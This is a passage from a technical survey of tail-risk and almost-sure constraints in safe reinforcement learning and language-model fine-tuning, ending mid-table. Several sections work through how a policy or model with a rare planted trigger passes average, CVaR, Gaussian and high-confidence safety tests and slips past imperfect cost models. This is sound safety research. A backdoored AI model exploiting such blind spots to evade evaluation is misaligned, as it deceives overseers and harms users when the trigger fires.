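- 1/(vN) when the method counts violations, where v is the probability of a violation;
- 1/(εN) for CVaR;
- 1/(fN) for the Cantelli constraint, where f is the share of episodes with any cost at all.

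As ε shrinks, the tail contains fewer of the N episodes, while the mean and variance are still computed from all the episodes that have a cost. Measurements on one of the paper's benchmarks agreed with the theory. The noise of the other two estimates grew as ε approached zero, while the noise of the Cantelli estimate stayed flat.

This advantage does not extend to the most worrying triggers. The delivery robot that harms somebody on one trip in 1,000 and has no cost on the rest has an f of 0.001, so most episodes give Canary no information either. Giving each harmless trip a small cost of 1 raises f to 1, but then the proof's other assumptions fail. The proof requires the average of C⁴, divided by the square of the average of C², to stay below a fixed constant. For this robot the ratio is about 1,000, because one trip in 1,000 contributes nearly all of the variance. The estimate is about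 as noisy as a direct count of an event with probability 1/1000.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary in three simulated environments, with ε at 2% and 30 training runs for each method. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward, and its cost is the energy it uses. In PointGoal, a robot seeks a target among hazardous areas. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid where each visit to an icy tile costs 1. For the second half of training, the table gives the share of episodes over the limit, with the average reward in brackets. CPPO and CVaR-CPO are two earlier methods with a CVaR constraint.

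| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4% (1,321) | 51.2% (69.0) | 30.8% (1.00) |
| CPO, counting violations | 3.0% (203) | 6.0% (12.1) | 4.1% (0.96) |
| CPPO | 4.8% (48) | 4.5% (7.3) | 35.4% (1.00) |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% (123) | 1.5% (6.4) | 2.0% (0.93) |
| Canary | 0.2% (81) | 1.1% (4.0) | 1.6% (0.67) |

Canary had the lowest share of violations in every environment. Its share stayed within 2% in all 30 training runs on EcoAnt and in 87% of runs on each of the others. CVaR-CPO stayed within 2% in as many runs as Canary on PointGoal, with a higher average reward, but in only 53% of runs on IcyLake and none on EcoAnt. Tuning does not seem to have favoured Canary, since Tangri and Calliess searched for settings only for CPPO.

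Canary gave up a lot of reward. On PointGoal, it earned 4.0 where the unconstrained method earned 69.0. On IcyLake, it earned less than three quarters of the reward of CVaR-CPO, which averaged right at the limit. In separate tests on IcyLake with different values of ε, the share of violations settled at between a quarter and a half of what the constraint allowed. A developer could have used the rest of that allowance to earn more reward.

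On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every Canary training run ended up violating the Cantelli constraint, although most satisfied the chance constraint that it was meant to guarantee. The mean was typically 6.1 standard deviations from the limit on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, short of the required 7. The bound on triggered cost derived above applies only to policies that meet the Cantelli constraint, so it would not have covered these policies.

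The same figures are evidence against Gaussian estimates of the tail. A Gaussian would put violations at roughly one episode in a billion on EcoAnt (6.1 standard deviations) and one in ten million on PointGoal (5.0). Tangri and Calliess found that violations were about 2 million times as frequent as that on EcoAnt and 30,000 times as frequent on PointGoal, though no attacker had tampered with either environment.

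### Extreme Value Policy Optimization

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the idea of fitting a curve to the tail but take the curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the excess of a random quantity over a high threshold u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

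P(C − u > x, given C > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/s)^(−1/ξ).

The scale s stretches the curve, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is 0.5, for example, the probability of a very large excess falls as the inverse square of its size, far more slowly than in a Gaussian tail.

Their method, called EVO, sets u at the average cost. It fits s and ξ to the episodes above that average and reads off a margin m, a high quantile of the fitted excess. The constraint is then

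E[C] + m ≤ d.

A heavier tail gives a larger margin, which pushes the average further below the limit. Gao and colleagues compared this margin with a constant one, which kept the cost within the limit but earned less reward.

Extreme episodes are scarce, so EVO replays samples with unusually high reward or cost more often during training. It also adds stored samples from earlier policies to the fit, after multiplying each sample's cost by the ratio of the new policy's probability of the action to the old policy's. The usual correction for a change of policy is to change how much each old sample counts. Multiplying the cost instead produces values that no episode incurred, although Gao and colleagues report that the extra samples made the fit less variable.

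EVO is described as having zero constraint violations, but this applies only to expected cost. The first theorem bounds the expected cost after an update by d − m plus an error that depends on how far the policy has moved, so the expected cost stays within the limit d if m is at least as large as the error. Individual episodes can still exceed d. According to a second theorem, they do so less often than under an ordinary expected-cost constraint, provided that the fitted curve is right.

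The experiments covered eight tasks with six training runs each and a cost limit of 25. In four tasks a robot navigated around obstacles or boundaries, and in the other four it had to move under a speed limit. EVO's average cost came within the limit early in training and stayed there, while CPO exceeded it on one of the navigation tasks. Gao and colleagues score each method by its average return divided by the share of training episodes that broke the limit, plus a small constant. They scale the five methods' scores on each task to sum to 1, so the average is 0.2.

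| Task | EVO | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car, reach goal | 0.267 | 0.212 |
| Car, circle | 0.237 | 0.229 |
| Point robot, reach goal | 0.275 | 0.192 |
| Point robot, circle | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 0.233 | 0.231 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.219 | 0.214 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 0.213 | 0.214 |

EVO has clearly the best score in the two tasks with a goal. Under the speed limits, it scores about the same as Saute RL, which is designed to satisfy the constraint almost surely. The score combines reward and safety, so it does not show how often EVO broke the limit or how severe those episodes were.

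The fit needed little data. On one task EVO met the limit with only 10 samples for the fit, and on another it did so consistently with more than 20. Fitting took less than ten seconds of a training run of about 12 hours. Ten episodes can show that costs vary a good deal, which a larger margin helps with, but they can hardly reveal an event that occurs once in 1,000.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs differ little from normal ones, because the theory requires a sufficiently high threshold. The average is rarely a high threshold. If costs are symmetrically distributed, half of all episodes lie above the average, and the fitted curve mostly describes ordinary variation.

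### When the trigger is deliberate

A fitted tail predicts large costs from moderate ones, which makes sense when both arise in the same way. A robot that sometimes clips one hazard may occasionally clip five, so the frequency of small collisions helps estimate the frequency of large ones. A planted trigger is a separate cause of harm, so the cost and frequency of the harm it causes may be far from the curve that fits the ordinary episodes.

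In this example, a policy's ordinary episodes have roughly Gaussian costs with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A trigger appears in one episode in 10,000 and causes harm of 10,000. About nine in ten batches of 1,000 episodes will contain no trigger. The table shows what each method would estimate with α and ε at 1% and a cost limit of 25.

| Quantity and its limit | Batch without the trigger | Batch with one triggered episode | True value |
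| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of episodes above 25 (limit 1%) | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Average of the worst 1% (limit 25) | about 10 | about 1,010 | about 110 |
| Gaussian estimate of that average (limit 25) | 10.3 | about 860 | about 270 |
| Cantelli, μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) (limit 25) | 24.9 | about 3,160 | about 1,000 |

The planted policy passes every test in a batch without the trigger. The cautious Cantelli constraint does no better than the Gaussian one, because both use a mean and variance computed from episodes in which the trigger never appears.

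When a batch contains one triggered episode, the policy still satisfies the chance constraint, because violations really are rarer than 1%. The other three estimates jump far above the limit, and the next update strongly discourages whatever the policy did in that episode. This effect may not last, because nine of the next ten batches will probably contain no triggered episodes, and methods that adjust to the latest batch then go back to maximizing reward.

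EVO's response would be harder to predict. A single triggered episode raises the batch's average cost from 5 to 15, which is higher than the cost of almost every ordinary episode. EVO also uses that average as its threshold, so it would have only one point to fit two parameters, unless stored episodes from earlier policies supplied more.

None of the benchmarks in these papers contains a deliberately placed violation. Chow and colleagues drew prices from a random process. The robots of Yang, Jung, Gao and their colleagues met hazards in fixed or random positions, moving obstacles, boundaries and speed limits. Tangri and Calliess used energy consumption, hazardous areas and icy tiles. In each case the tail arises from chance, task difficulty and the incentive to take shortcuts. An earlier test by Chow, Tamar and colleagues came closer because it displaced obstacles after training, but no opponent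 chose their positions.

The papers therefore test tail constraints against one of the three adversaries, the trained system that earns reward by breaking rules, with allowances of 2% to 20% of episodes. The evidence that tail constraints help against this adversary is fairly good. On most tasks, methods that estimate the tail well reduce violations that an average constraint leaves in place. But the papers report costs over all episodes and not separately for particular situations, so even for this adversary a reader cannot tell whether the remaining violations were scattered or shared a trigger. A simple way to test this would be to add a coloured marking to one PointGoal layout in 1,000, reward the robot for crossing hazards only when the marking is present, and report the cost of those episodes separately.

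## Tail constraints in the training of language models

The prompts sent to a language model vary, and so do its answers to the same prompt. Rare harm can therefore come from an unusual prompt that the model always answers badly, or from an occasional bad answer to an ordinary prompt. Another trained network assigns the cost of each response, and its errors can change which responses fall in the tail.

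### Rare prompts and rare responses

Suppose each harmful response has a cost of 100 and every other response has a cost of 0. Model A responds harmfully to every prompt that contains its trigger, and only to those prompts. The trigger appears in one prompt in 1,000. Model B has no trigger, but each of its responses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, whatever the prompt. Both models have an average cost of 0.1. The table compares three ways to measure their tails, with α set to 1%.

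| Measure | Model A, rare prompt | Model B, rare response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR over prompts and responses together | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR over the responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.1 | 10 |
| Average cost for each prompt, then CVaR over prompts | 10 | 0.1 |

Only the pooled measure, which ranks all prompt–response pairs together, reflects both problems. Averaging each prompt's CVaR over all prompts dilutes a rare prompt again. With non-negative costs, a limit of L on this averaged measure allows a triggered cost of up to L/p, the same as an ordinary expected-cost limit. The averaged measure therefore gives little protection against conditional misalignment, in which a model misbehaves only in particular contexts.

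Negative costs weaken the pooled measure too. If episodes without the trigger have an average cost of −a, and p is smaller than α, the earlier argument gives

E[C | T] ≤ αL/p + a(α − p)/p.

With L = 0, a = 10, α = 1% and p = 1/1000, the triggered cost can reach 90 under a CVaR constraint, compared with 9,990 under an average constraint. CVaR therefore removes most, but not all, of the compensation from untriggered episodes.

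Pooling also requires costs that are comparable between prompts. Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between costs for the same prompt, so adding 20 to the cost of every response to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. Comparisons within prompts therefore cannot determine whether a bad response to one prompt is worse than a bad response to another. The safety labels in Safe RLHF help to fix the zero point.

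### Training on the worst responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective instead of adding a constraint. At each iteration, the model responds to a batch of prompts, a reward model scores the responses, and the algorithm updates the model only on the lowest-scoring share. Because the algorithm ranks the whole batch together, it uses the pooled measure. The share starts as the full batch, so that the model also learns from good responses, and gradually shrinks to α.

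They tested the method by training GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, the continuations had an average sentiment score of −2.47 after supervised fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. The last two figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. Risk-averse training also did better on the hardest prompts in two toxicity tasks and, in a single run, with the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. The text became slightly less fluent.

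The tail in these results is made up of hard prompts, and the scores average over the responses to them, so they do not measure how bad the worst responses were. The paper's comparison of settings used the worst 20% to 40% of each batch. At 20%, a response to a rare trigger can get at most five times its normal weight. The objective also sets no ceiling on cost, so it does not bound triggered harm.

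A smaller α would focus training on rarer failures but leave fewer samples to learn from. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) proposes sampling low-reward responses more often to give the model more updates on rare failures. However, sampling more responses cannot reveal a trigger that appears in none of the training prompts.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes α as an input, so a developer can choose the degree of caution after training. A small network uses α to mix several sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. A second network predicts ν, the threshold in the CVaR formula where the tail begins, for each prompt and α. Training covered tails of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tests used the sizes in between.

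In one task, the only aim was to reduce harmfulness, using the cost model from Safe RLHF. The table shows results for Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. Lower costs are better.

| Training | Average cost, worst 20% | Average cost, worst 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| Risk-averse, worst 90% | −5.57 | −8.74 |
| Risk-averse, worst 10% | −8.48 | −9.14 |
| Risk-conditioned | −8.54 | −9.19 |

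Training on the worst 90%, which is nearly an ordinary average, left much higher safety costs in the tail than training on the worst 10%. The risk-conditioned model matched the models that specialised in one tail size. Liu and colleagues also had Gemma 4, a separate language model, compare responses for safety. It chose the specialised model's responses in 52% to 56% of comparisons, so the risk-conditioned model did only slightly worse.

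The objective, however, is the one in the third row of the first table, which takes CVaR over the responses to each prompt and averages the result over prompts. It therefore addresses rare bad responses more directly than triggers in rare prompts. The safety task also had no competing reward for helpfulness, so the results do not show whether the model would avoid violations that earn reward.

Making caution adjustable is risky because anyone who controls α can choose a larger tail and make the model less cautious. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers of high-stakes systems restrict users to a tested range of α values. They also say that there is no accepted procedure for choosing α.

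### Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method from Chittepu and colleagues, compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. RAD starts from first-order stochastic dominance, which here requires that the new model's cost be no more likely than the reference model's to exceed any given threshold.

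The condition is easier to use in terms of quantiles. Let Q(t) be the cost at position t when a model's episodes are ranked from lowest to highest cost, where t runs from 0 to 1. Dominance holds if Q_new(t) ≤ Q_ref(t) for every t.

This would give a strong guarantee about triggers. Episodes that contain a trigger of probability p cannot have a higher average cost than the worst share p of all episodes, so

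E[C | T] ≤ CVaR_p(C_new) ≤ CVaR_p(C_ref).

The bound holds for every p above zero, even when costs are negative, but it is weak if the reference model itself has high tail costs. Dominance does not depend on which prompts the costs come from, so the new model may become harmful on a prompt that the reference handled well if it improves on another.

RAD does not impose dominance directly. It adds up the improvements over the reference and requires the total, G, to reach a target κ:

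G = ∫ w(t) max(Q_ref(t) − Q_new(t), 0) dt ≥ κ.

The weights w(t) average 1. Setting every weight to 1 treats all positions alike. A weight of 1/α on the worst share α and zero elsewhere gives CVaR. Other choices, with weights that rise toward the worst positions, give spectral risk measures.

The positive part in G counts improvements and discards deteriorations. Let D be the sum of deteriorations, with the same weights as G. Suppose the reference has a cost of 1 in every episode, while the new model has a cost of 0 in 99% of episodes and 50 in the rest. The table shows the result for three weightings.

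| Weighting | Improvement G | Deterioration D | Weighted cost, reference | Weighted cost, new model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst 10% | 0.90 | 4.90 | 1 | 5 |
| Worst 1% | 0 | 49 | 1 | 50 |

With equal weights, the new model passes for any κ up to 0.99, although the average cost of its worst 1% has risen fiftyfold. With CVaR weighting over the worst 10%, the tail size used in the paper's experiments, it still passes for any κ up to 0.9, because the 9% of positions that improve contribute 0.9 to G. Meanwhile, the CVaR that the constraint should control rises from 1 to 5. The constraint excludes the model only if the tail is no larger than the spike.

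Increasing the cost of the spike, by any amount, does not change G. If the cost is 5,000 instead of 50, the average cost rises to 50 and the CVaR of the worst 10% rises to 500. An ordinary expected-cost constraint would reject that model, so in this respect the constraint as written is weaker than the one it replaces. RePO takes the positive part of cost to stop safe responses from cancelling harmful ones, but here taking the positive part removes the harmful ones from the calculation.

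The paper's theorems do not close the gap. They show that

weighted cost of the new model = weighted cost of the reference − G + D.

A large G therefore guarantees a lower CVaR only if D is small, a condition the paper states. The paper says that D typically approaches zero as training converges, but does not prove it. Requiring D to be zero would exclude the example, because zero D is equivalent to dominance when the weighting covers every position.

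The training update gives some protection against the spike. RAD estimates G by matching quantiles from the two models, with smoothing to make the gradient easier to calculate. Each response receives credit for every quantile at or above its cost, in proportion to how much lowering that quantile would increase G. Lower-cost responses receive more credit, so training discourages the spike as long as the multiplier λ is above zero. But a response that costs more than anything in the reference sample receives no credit, whether its cost is 50 or 5,000. The update therefore acts on how often such responses occur but not on how severe they are. In addition, λ falls once G exceeds κ.

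### RAD compared with Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, and BeaverTails, a dataset with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmfulness, in their experiments. They trained the cost model with the standard Bradley–Terry loss and set κ to 10. The reference model had an average cost of about zero, so they gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 for comparison.

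They also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two models gave the less harmful response. The table gives averages over three training runs, and the remaining HarmBench comparisons were ties. The linear, Wang, power and exponential weightings all rise smoothly towards the highest-cost responses.

| Training | Safe on BeaverTails, by the cost model | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: more harmful |
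| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, 90% quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, so the gains seem to come from emphasising the tail. The CVaR version produced the largest number of safe responses. Although its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, the average cost of its worst 10% of responses was clearly lower. This comparison subtracts deteriorations from improvements, so it measures a real reduction in CVaR and is not affected by the flaw in the constraint.

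That reduction came with some loss of helpfulness. The reward model scored Safe RLHF's responses higher than those of the CVaR, quantile and linear versions, and about the same as those of the other four.

The results on HarmBench are less certain. The power and exponential versions had the clearest advantage, while the CVaR version led by less than four percentage points, with standard deviations of seven or eight points between runs. Safe RLHF also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, which may account for part of any difference. None of these tests measured a tail smaller than the worst 10%, so a trigger present in one prompt in 1,000 could have gone unnoticed.

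### High confidence in an average

A year earlier, some of the same researchers had addressed a different weakness of Safe RLHF. A model may seem to meet the average constraint on its training data and still break it on new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) proposed HC-RLHF, which tests the model on separate data before release.

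The method sets aside part of the prompts and trains a candidate on the rest. It then samples m responses to the held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost,

Ĉ + t × s/√m,

where Ĉ is the sample mean, s is the sample standard deviation and t comes from Student's t distribution. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution. Under the method's assumptions, the chance that it returns a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the developer chooses.

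Training also uses a stricter constraint, Ĉ + K × s ≤ d, to help candidates pass. This resembles the Gaussian formula for CVaR, but K shrinks towards zero as the batch and the held-out set grow, because K × s allows for uncertainty about the mean. The multiplier in CVaR stays fixed because individual episodes vary however much data the developer has.

The guarantee therefore does not cover the tail of the cost distribution. Suppose ordinary responses have an average cost of −5, with a standard deviation of 2, and one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger that leads to a response with a cost of 10,000. The true average is about −4, so HC-RLHF would be right to certify this model under a limit of zero.

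The guarantee also assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when a rare event dominates the average. If the triggered response has a cost of 100,000, the true average is about 5, which exceeds the limit. A test on 4,000 prompts would contain no trigger about 67% of the time. The upper bound would then be close to −5, and the model would pass even with δ set to 10%.

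In experiments with δ at 10%, all 30 models that HC-RLHF trained from Qwen2-1.5B passed the test and met the average-cost limit on a larger held-out dataset. The researchers also tried five limits, from 0 down to −12, on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The guarantee assumes that prompts do not change after training, so Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become more common in use. An attacker who finds a trigger can make such prompts more common.

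### When the cost model is wrong

These methods can limit only harm that the cost model recognises. Pandit and colleagues, who developed Certifiable Safe RLHF, argue that Safe RLHF's cost model can mark harmless responses as unsafe because rankings outnumber safety labels. K responses to a prompt have K labels but K(K − 1)/2 possible comparisons, so five responses have five labels and ten comparisons.

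In their example, two responses are both safe, but annotators always rank one as more harmful. They fix the less harmful response's score at −0.9. With two comparisons per label, the loss is lowest when the more harmful one scores about 0.1, just inside the unsafe range. This result depends on holding the first score fixed. If training could lower both scores, it could satisfy the rankings and the labels by putting both scores far below zero with a wide gap between them. Rankings can therefore lead to a safe response being scored as unsafe, but they don't have to.

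Their tests offer stronger evidence that the cost model made mistakes. The model classed one response as unsafe even though the response refused to help obtain government data, calling social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues attribute such errors to the model scoring alarming words without regard to context.

They then trained a classifier on 2,500 responses, each labelled safe or unsafe on its own. Human reviewers checked both systems' labels on 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. The old cost model marked 94 as safe, and the reviewers agreed on 86. The new classifier marked 786 as safe, and the reviewers agreed on 714, so the old model had missed at least 628 safe responses. Using other prompts, Peng and colleagues had found that a cost model rated 91% of a Safe RLHF model's responses safe, so the size of the problem probably depends heavily on the test.

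The new classifier was much better at recognising safe responses, but with both systems, about 9% of the responses marked as safe were harmful. Under a tail constraint, a harmful response marked as safe may never enter the tail.

False alarms can also displace harmful responses from the tail. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful, and 50 harmless ones receive equally high harm scores. The worst 1% then contains 10 of these 51 responses, chosen more or less at random, and includes the harmful one only about a fifth of the time. Training therefore mostly penalizes harmless responses.

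Certifiable Safe RLHF still constrains an average during training. Its guarantee for individual responses comes from a separate step when the model is in use. The system draws several candidate responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest value of

r − λ max(c − d, 0),

where r is the candidate's reward and c is its cost. If at least one candidate costs no more than d, a large enough λ ensures that the chosen response costs at most d + ε. The proof sets λ at the maximum reward divided by ε, which is enough if rewards are never negative. If they range from −R to R, λ must be twice as large.

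With 10 candidates, this method produced more than 90% safe responses, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. How much it helps against a trigger depends on how often the model still responds safely when triggered. If each response to a triggered prompt has an independent 20% chance of being safe, all 10 candidates will be harmful about 11% of the time. If the trigger makes every response harmful, the system has no safe candidate to choose.

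## The case for constraints that hold in every episode

Chance and CVaR constraints both require a developer to choose a share of episodes, ε or α, and the right share depends on how often the system runs. Suppose a failure is irreversible, and the developer will accept at most a 1% chance that it ever happens. The probability of failure in each episode must then stay below about one in 100 million if the system runs for a million episodes, and below about one in 100 billion if it runs for a billion. Any fixed ε above zero becomes too large if the system runs for enough episodes, whereas an almost-sure constraint gives the same guarantee for any number of them. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of landing an aircraft, where a 99% chance of safety may not be enough.

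Paul Christiano, whose low-stakes setting excludes such failures, argues that they call for a different guarantee, that a system never fails too badly even when it does fail. Good average performance on the training distribution is little evidence of good performance on unfamiliar inputs, and it leaves room for rare failures on familiar ones. In either case, a powerful system could do irreversible damage before anybody retrained it. Christiano accepts benign failures, such as performing poorly on a strange input, and thinks that eliminating all of them is neither necessary nor possible. He aims instead to prevent malign failures, in which a system keeps working competently towards a goal that nobody intended.

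In Christiano's model, a catastrophe is an event that nobody is willing to let happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. During training, the developer can ask a judge whether any sequence of observations and actions is catastrophic, including sequences that have never occurred. Once the system is in use, there is no time to ask the judge, and one catastrophe counts as failure however well the other episodes went.

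### An agent that tracks its own damage

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares average and almost-sure constraints in a task with only two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to its starting point. Going right ends the episode. The almost-sure constraint allows at most 5 units of damage in any episode, so the best policy goes left five times and then right, doing exactly 5 units of damage every episode.

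The other constraint limits expected damage to c. The policy that Castellano and colleagues use for comparison goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. If c is 5, that probability is 5/6, so one episode in six has no damage, a third have more than 5 units, and about one in 38 has 20 or more.

The average constraint permits this spread but does not require it, since going left exactly five times also has an average damage of 5 and earns the same average reward. The spread arises because a policy based only on the current position cannot depend on how many times the agent has already gone left. Standard methods consider only memoryless policies like this, because they can do as well as any others under an expected-cost constraint. Under the almost-sure constraint, the only acceptable memoryless policy always goes right and earns nothing.

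Castellano and colleagues therefore give the agent one more number, the damage it can still do without breaking the limit, and prove that it needs no other memory. Their method then works out which actions to forbid. For each action a in each state s, it calculates k*(s, a), the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take that action and still be certain of staying within the limit:

k*(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of { D(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) }.

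D is 1 if the move to s′ can do damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum is the value for the worst next state, and the minimum is the value if the agent then takes its safest action. The algorithm starts with k* at zero everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. It forbids any action whose k* exceeds the agent's remaining budget.

An outcome with a probability of one in a million affects k* as much as a certain one, so rarity cannot dilute it, though an outcome of probability zero drops out of the formula altogether. The method only has to learn which outcomes are possible, and it can ignore how likely they are. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least μ, the method finds them all with probability 1 − δ by trying each action in each state

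N ≥ (1/μ) ln(2S²A/δ)

times, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Castellano and colleagues describe this as very few samples. With 100 states, 4 actions and δ at 1%, N is about 16,000 when μ is 1/1000, but 16 million when μ is one in a million. A trigger's rarity no longer weakens the constraint, but it still determines how much data the developer needs to find the trigger. The developer must also be able to try any action in any state on demand, which usually means having a simulator.

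### A four-step episode with a budget of 3

Researchers call this technique state augmentation because the remaining budget becomes part of the state the policy uses to choose actions. It also works with costs larger than 1.

Suppose a delivery robot makes a trip of four steps and can drive fast or carefully on each. Careful driving costs nothing on the first three steps and up to 1 on the last, in a crowded loading bay, so the robot has to keep 1 in reserve until then. Fast driving can cost up to 2, 1, 3 and 2 on the four steps. The third step crosses the marked floor, where fast driving costs nothing 999 times in 1,000 and 3 the other time. At each step, the robot

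1. adds the worst possible cost of driving fast to the reserve it needs for later steps;
2. rules out driving fast if the sum is larger than its remaining budget;
3. drives fast if it still may, and carefully otherwise;
4. subtracts the actual cost from the budget.

The table follows one trip with a budget of 3.

| Step | Budget before | Worst cost of driving fast, plus reserve | Choice | Actual cost | Budget after |
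| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | fast | 1 | 2 |
| Doorway | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | fast | 0 | 2 |
| Marked floor | 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 | careful | 0 | 2 |
| Loading bay | 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | fast | 2 | 0 |

If the robot had incurred a cost of 2 in the corridor, it would have had only 1 left and would have driven carefully the rest of the way. Either way, the total cannot exceed 3. Driving fast over the marked floor would add only 0.003 to the average cost of a trip, so an expected-cost constraint would do little to prevent it.

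Recent work applies the idea in other settings. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the remaining budget, the number of steps left and the context to limit each action while the system is running. For policies that learn from recorded data, *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) defines a set of safe actions for each combination of state and remaining budget.

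### Replacing the prohibition with a penalty

A robot with many sensors has too many possible states for a developer to calculate k* for each one. Sootla and colleagues keep the budget in the state but use a penalty to teach the agent which actions are dangerous. Their modified training environment subtracts each step's cost from the budget. Once the budget falls below zero, a penalty n replaces the ordinary reward on every remaining step. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then treat the modified task as unconstrained.

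An infinite penalty would enforce the almost-sure constraint exactly. If overspending had any probability above zero, the average penalty would be infinite, so a policy with a finite average penalty almost surely never overspends. A finite penalty gives no such guarantee, as Besanson's example showed.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, show what a finite penalty does guarantee. When an episode's total cost exceeds the limit b, they subtract λ times that total from its reward. Let G be the difference between the best average reward with no constraint and the best when every episode obeys the limit. The optimal policy cannot lose more than G to penalties on average, because obeying the limit in every episode would then be better. Each violation loses at least λb, so

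P(C > b) ≤ G/(λb).

Guaranteeing that violations are 100 times rarer therefore requires a penalty 100 times as large. Jiang and colleagues recommend an infinite penalty for critical tasks, such as routing an electric car that must not run out of charge before reaching a charging station.

Large penalties again caused trouble in training. When Sootla and colleagues trained an agent to balance a double pendulum, raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of test episodes with unusually high costs, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 produced more of them. They attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary cost of a step is between 0 and 1.

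Each method was trained five times, with 100 test episodes per trained policy in most experiments. When swinging a single pendulum upright, agents trained with state augmentation never exceeded the budget in testing, while agents trained with an average constraint sometimes did. On the double pendulum, the average-constrained agents favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others. They stayed within the budget on average, but some episodes resembled those of an agent with no constraint. In harder navigation tasks, a few episodes exceeded the budget even with state augmentation. A CVaR constraint on the worst 1% of episodes was fairly competitive there but failed on a task in which a robot had to reach a target while avoiding an unsafe region.

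A test of 500 episodes with no violations cannot show that the probability of a violation is zero. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores ways to estimate such probabilities without finding an input that causes the failure.

Tracking the budget also makes planning harder. If costs come in many sizes, the number of possible running totals can double at every step. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that finding any non-trivial, approximately optimal policy under such a budget is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The problem becomes manageable if the policy may exceed the budget slightly and the size of costs meets some limits. A developer who can't allow any excess could set the budget about 1% below the true limit, let the algorithm exceed it by 1%, and accept the loss of reward.

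### InferenceGuard

Ji and colleagues apply state augmentation to language models with a method called InferenceGuard. It adds the remaining budget to the state and controls which tokens the model produces at inference, without changing the model's parameters. They prove that an optimal policy for the version with an infinite penalty is almost surely safe if its average penalised cost is finite. The proof is the same as for Sootla's method. The theorem assumes that costs are never negative and that the model can complete its responses within the budget.

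InferenceGuard builds a response 32 tokens at a time. It samples 128 continuations and keeps the best quarter. It heavily penalizes any continuation that has used up the budget, or that a second network, the critic, predicts will use it up by the end of the response. It ranks the others by reward. If no continuation passes, InferenceGuard samples again and avoids the tokens it has already tried in the same positions.

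Ji and colleagues tested the method on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with a budget of 10 per response. They used Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which has. The table gives the share of responses within the budget, with the average reward in brackets. Beam search is a similar method that ranks continuations by reward minus a Lagrangian penalty on cost. ARGS chooses one token at a time, and the version in the table also uses the cost model.

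| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 29.5% (6.15) | 75.9% (5.83) |
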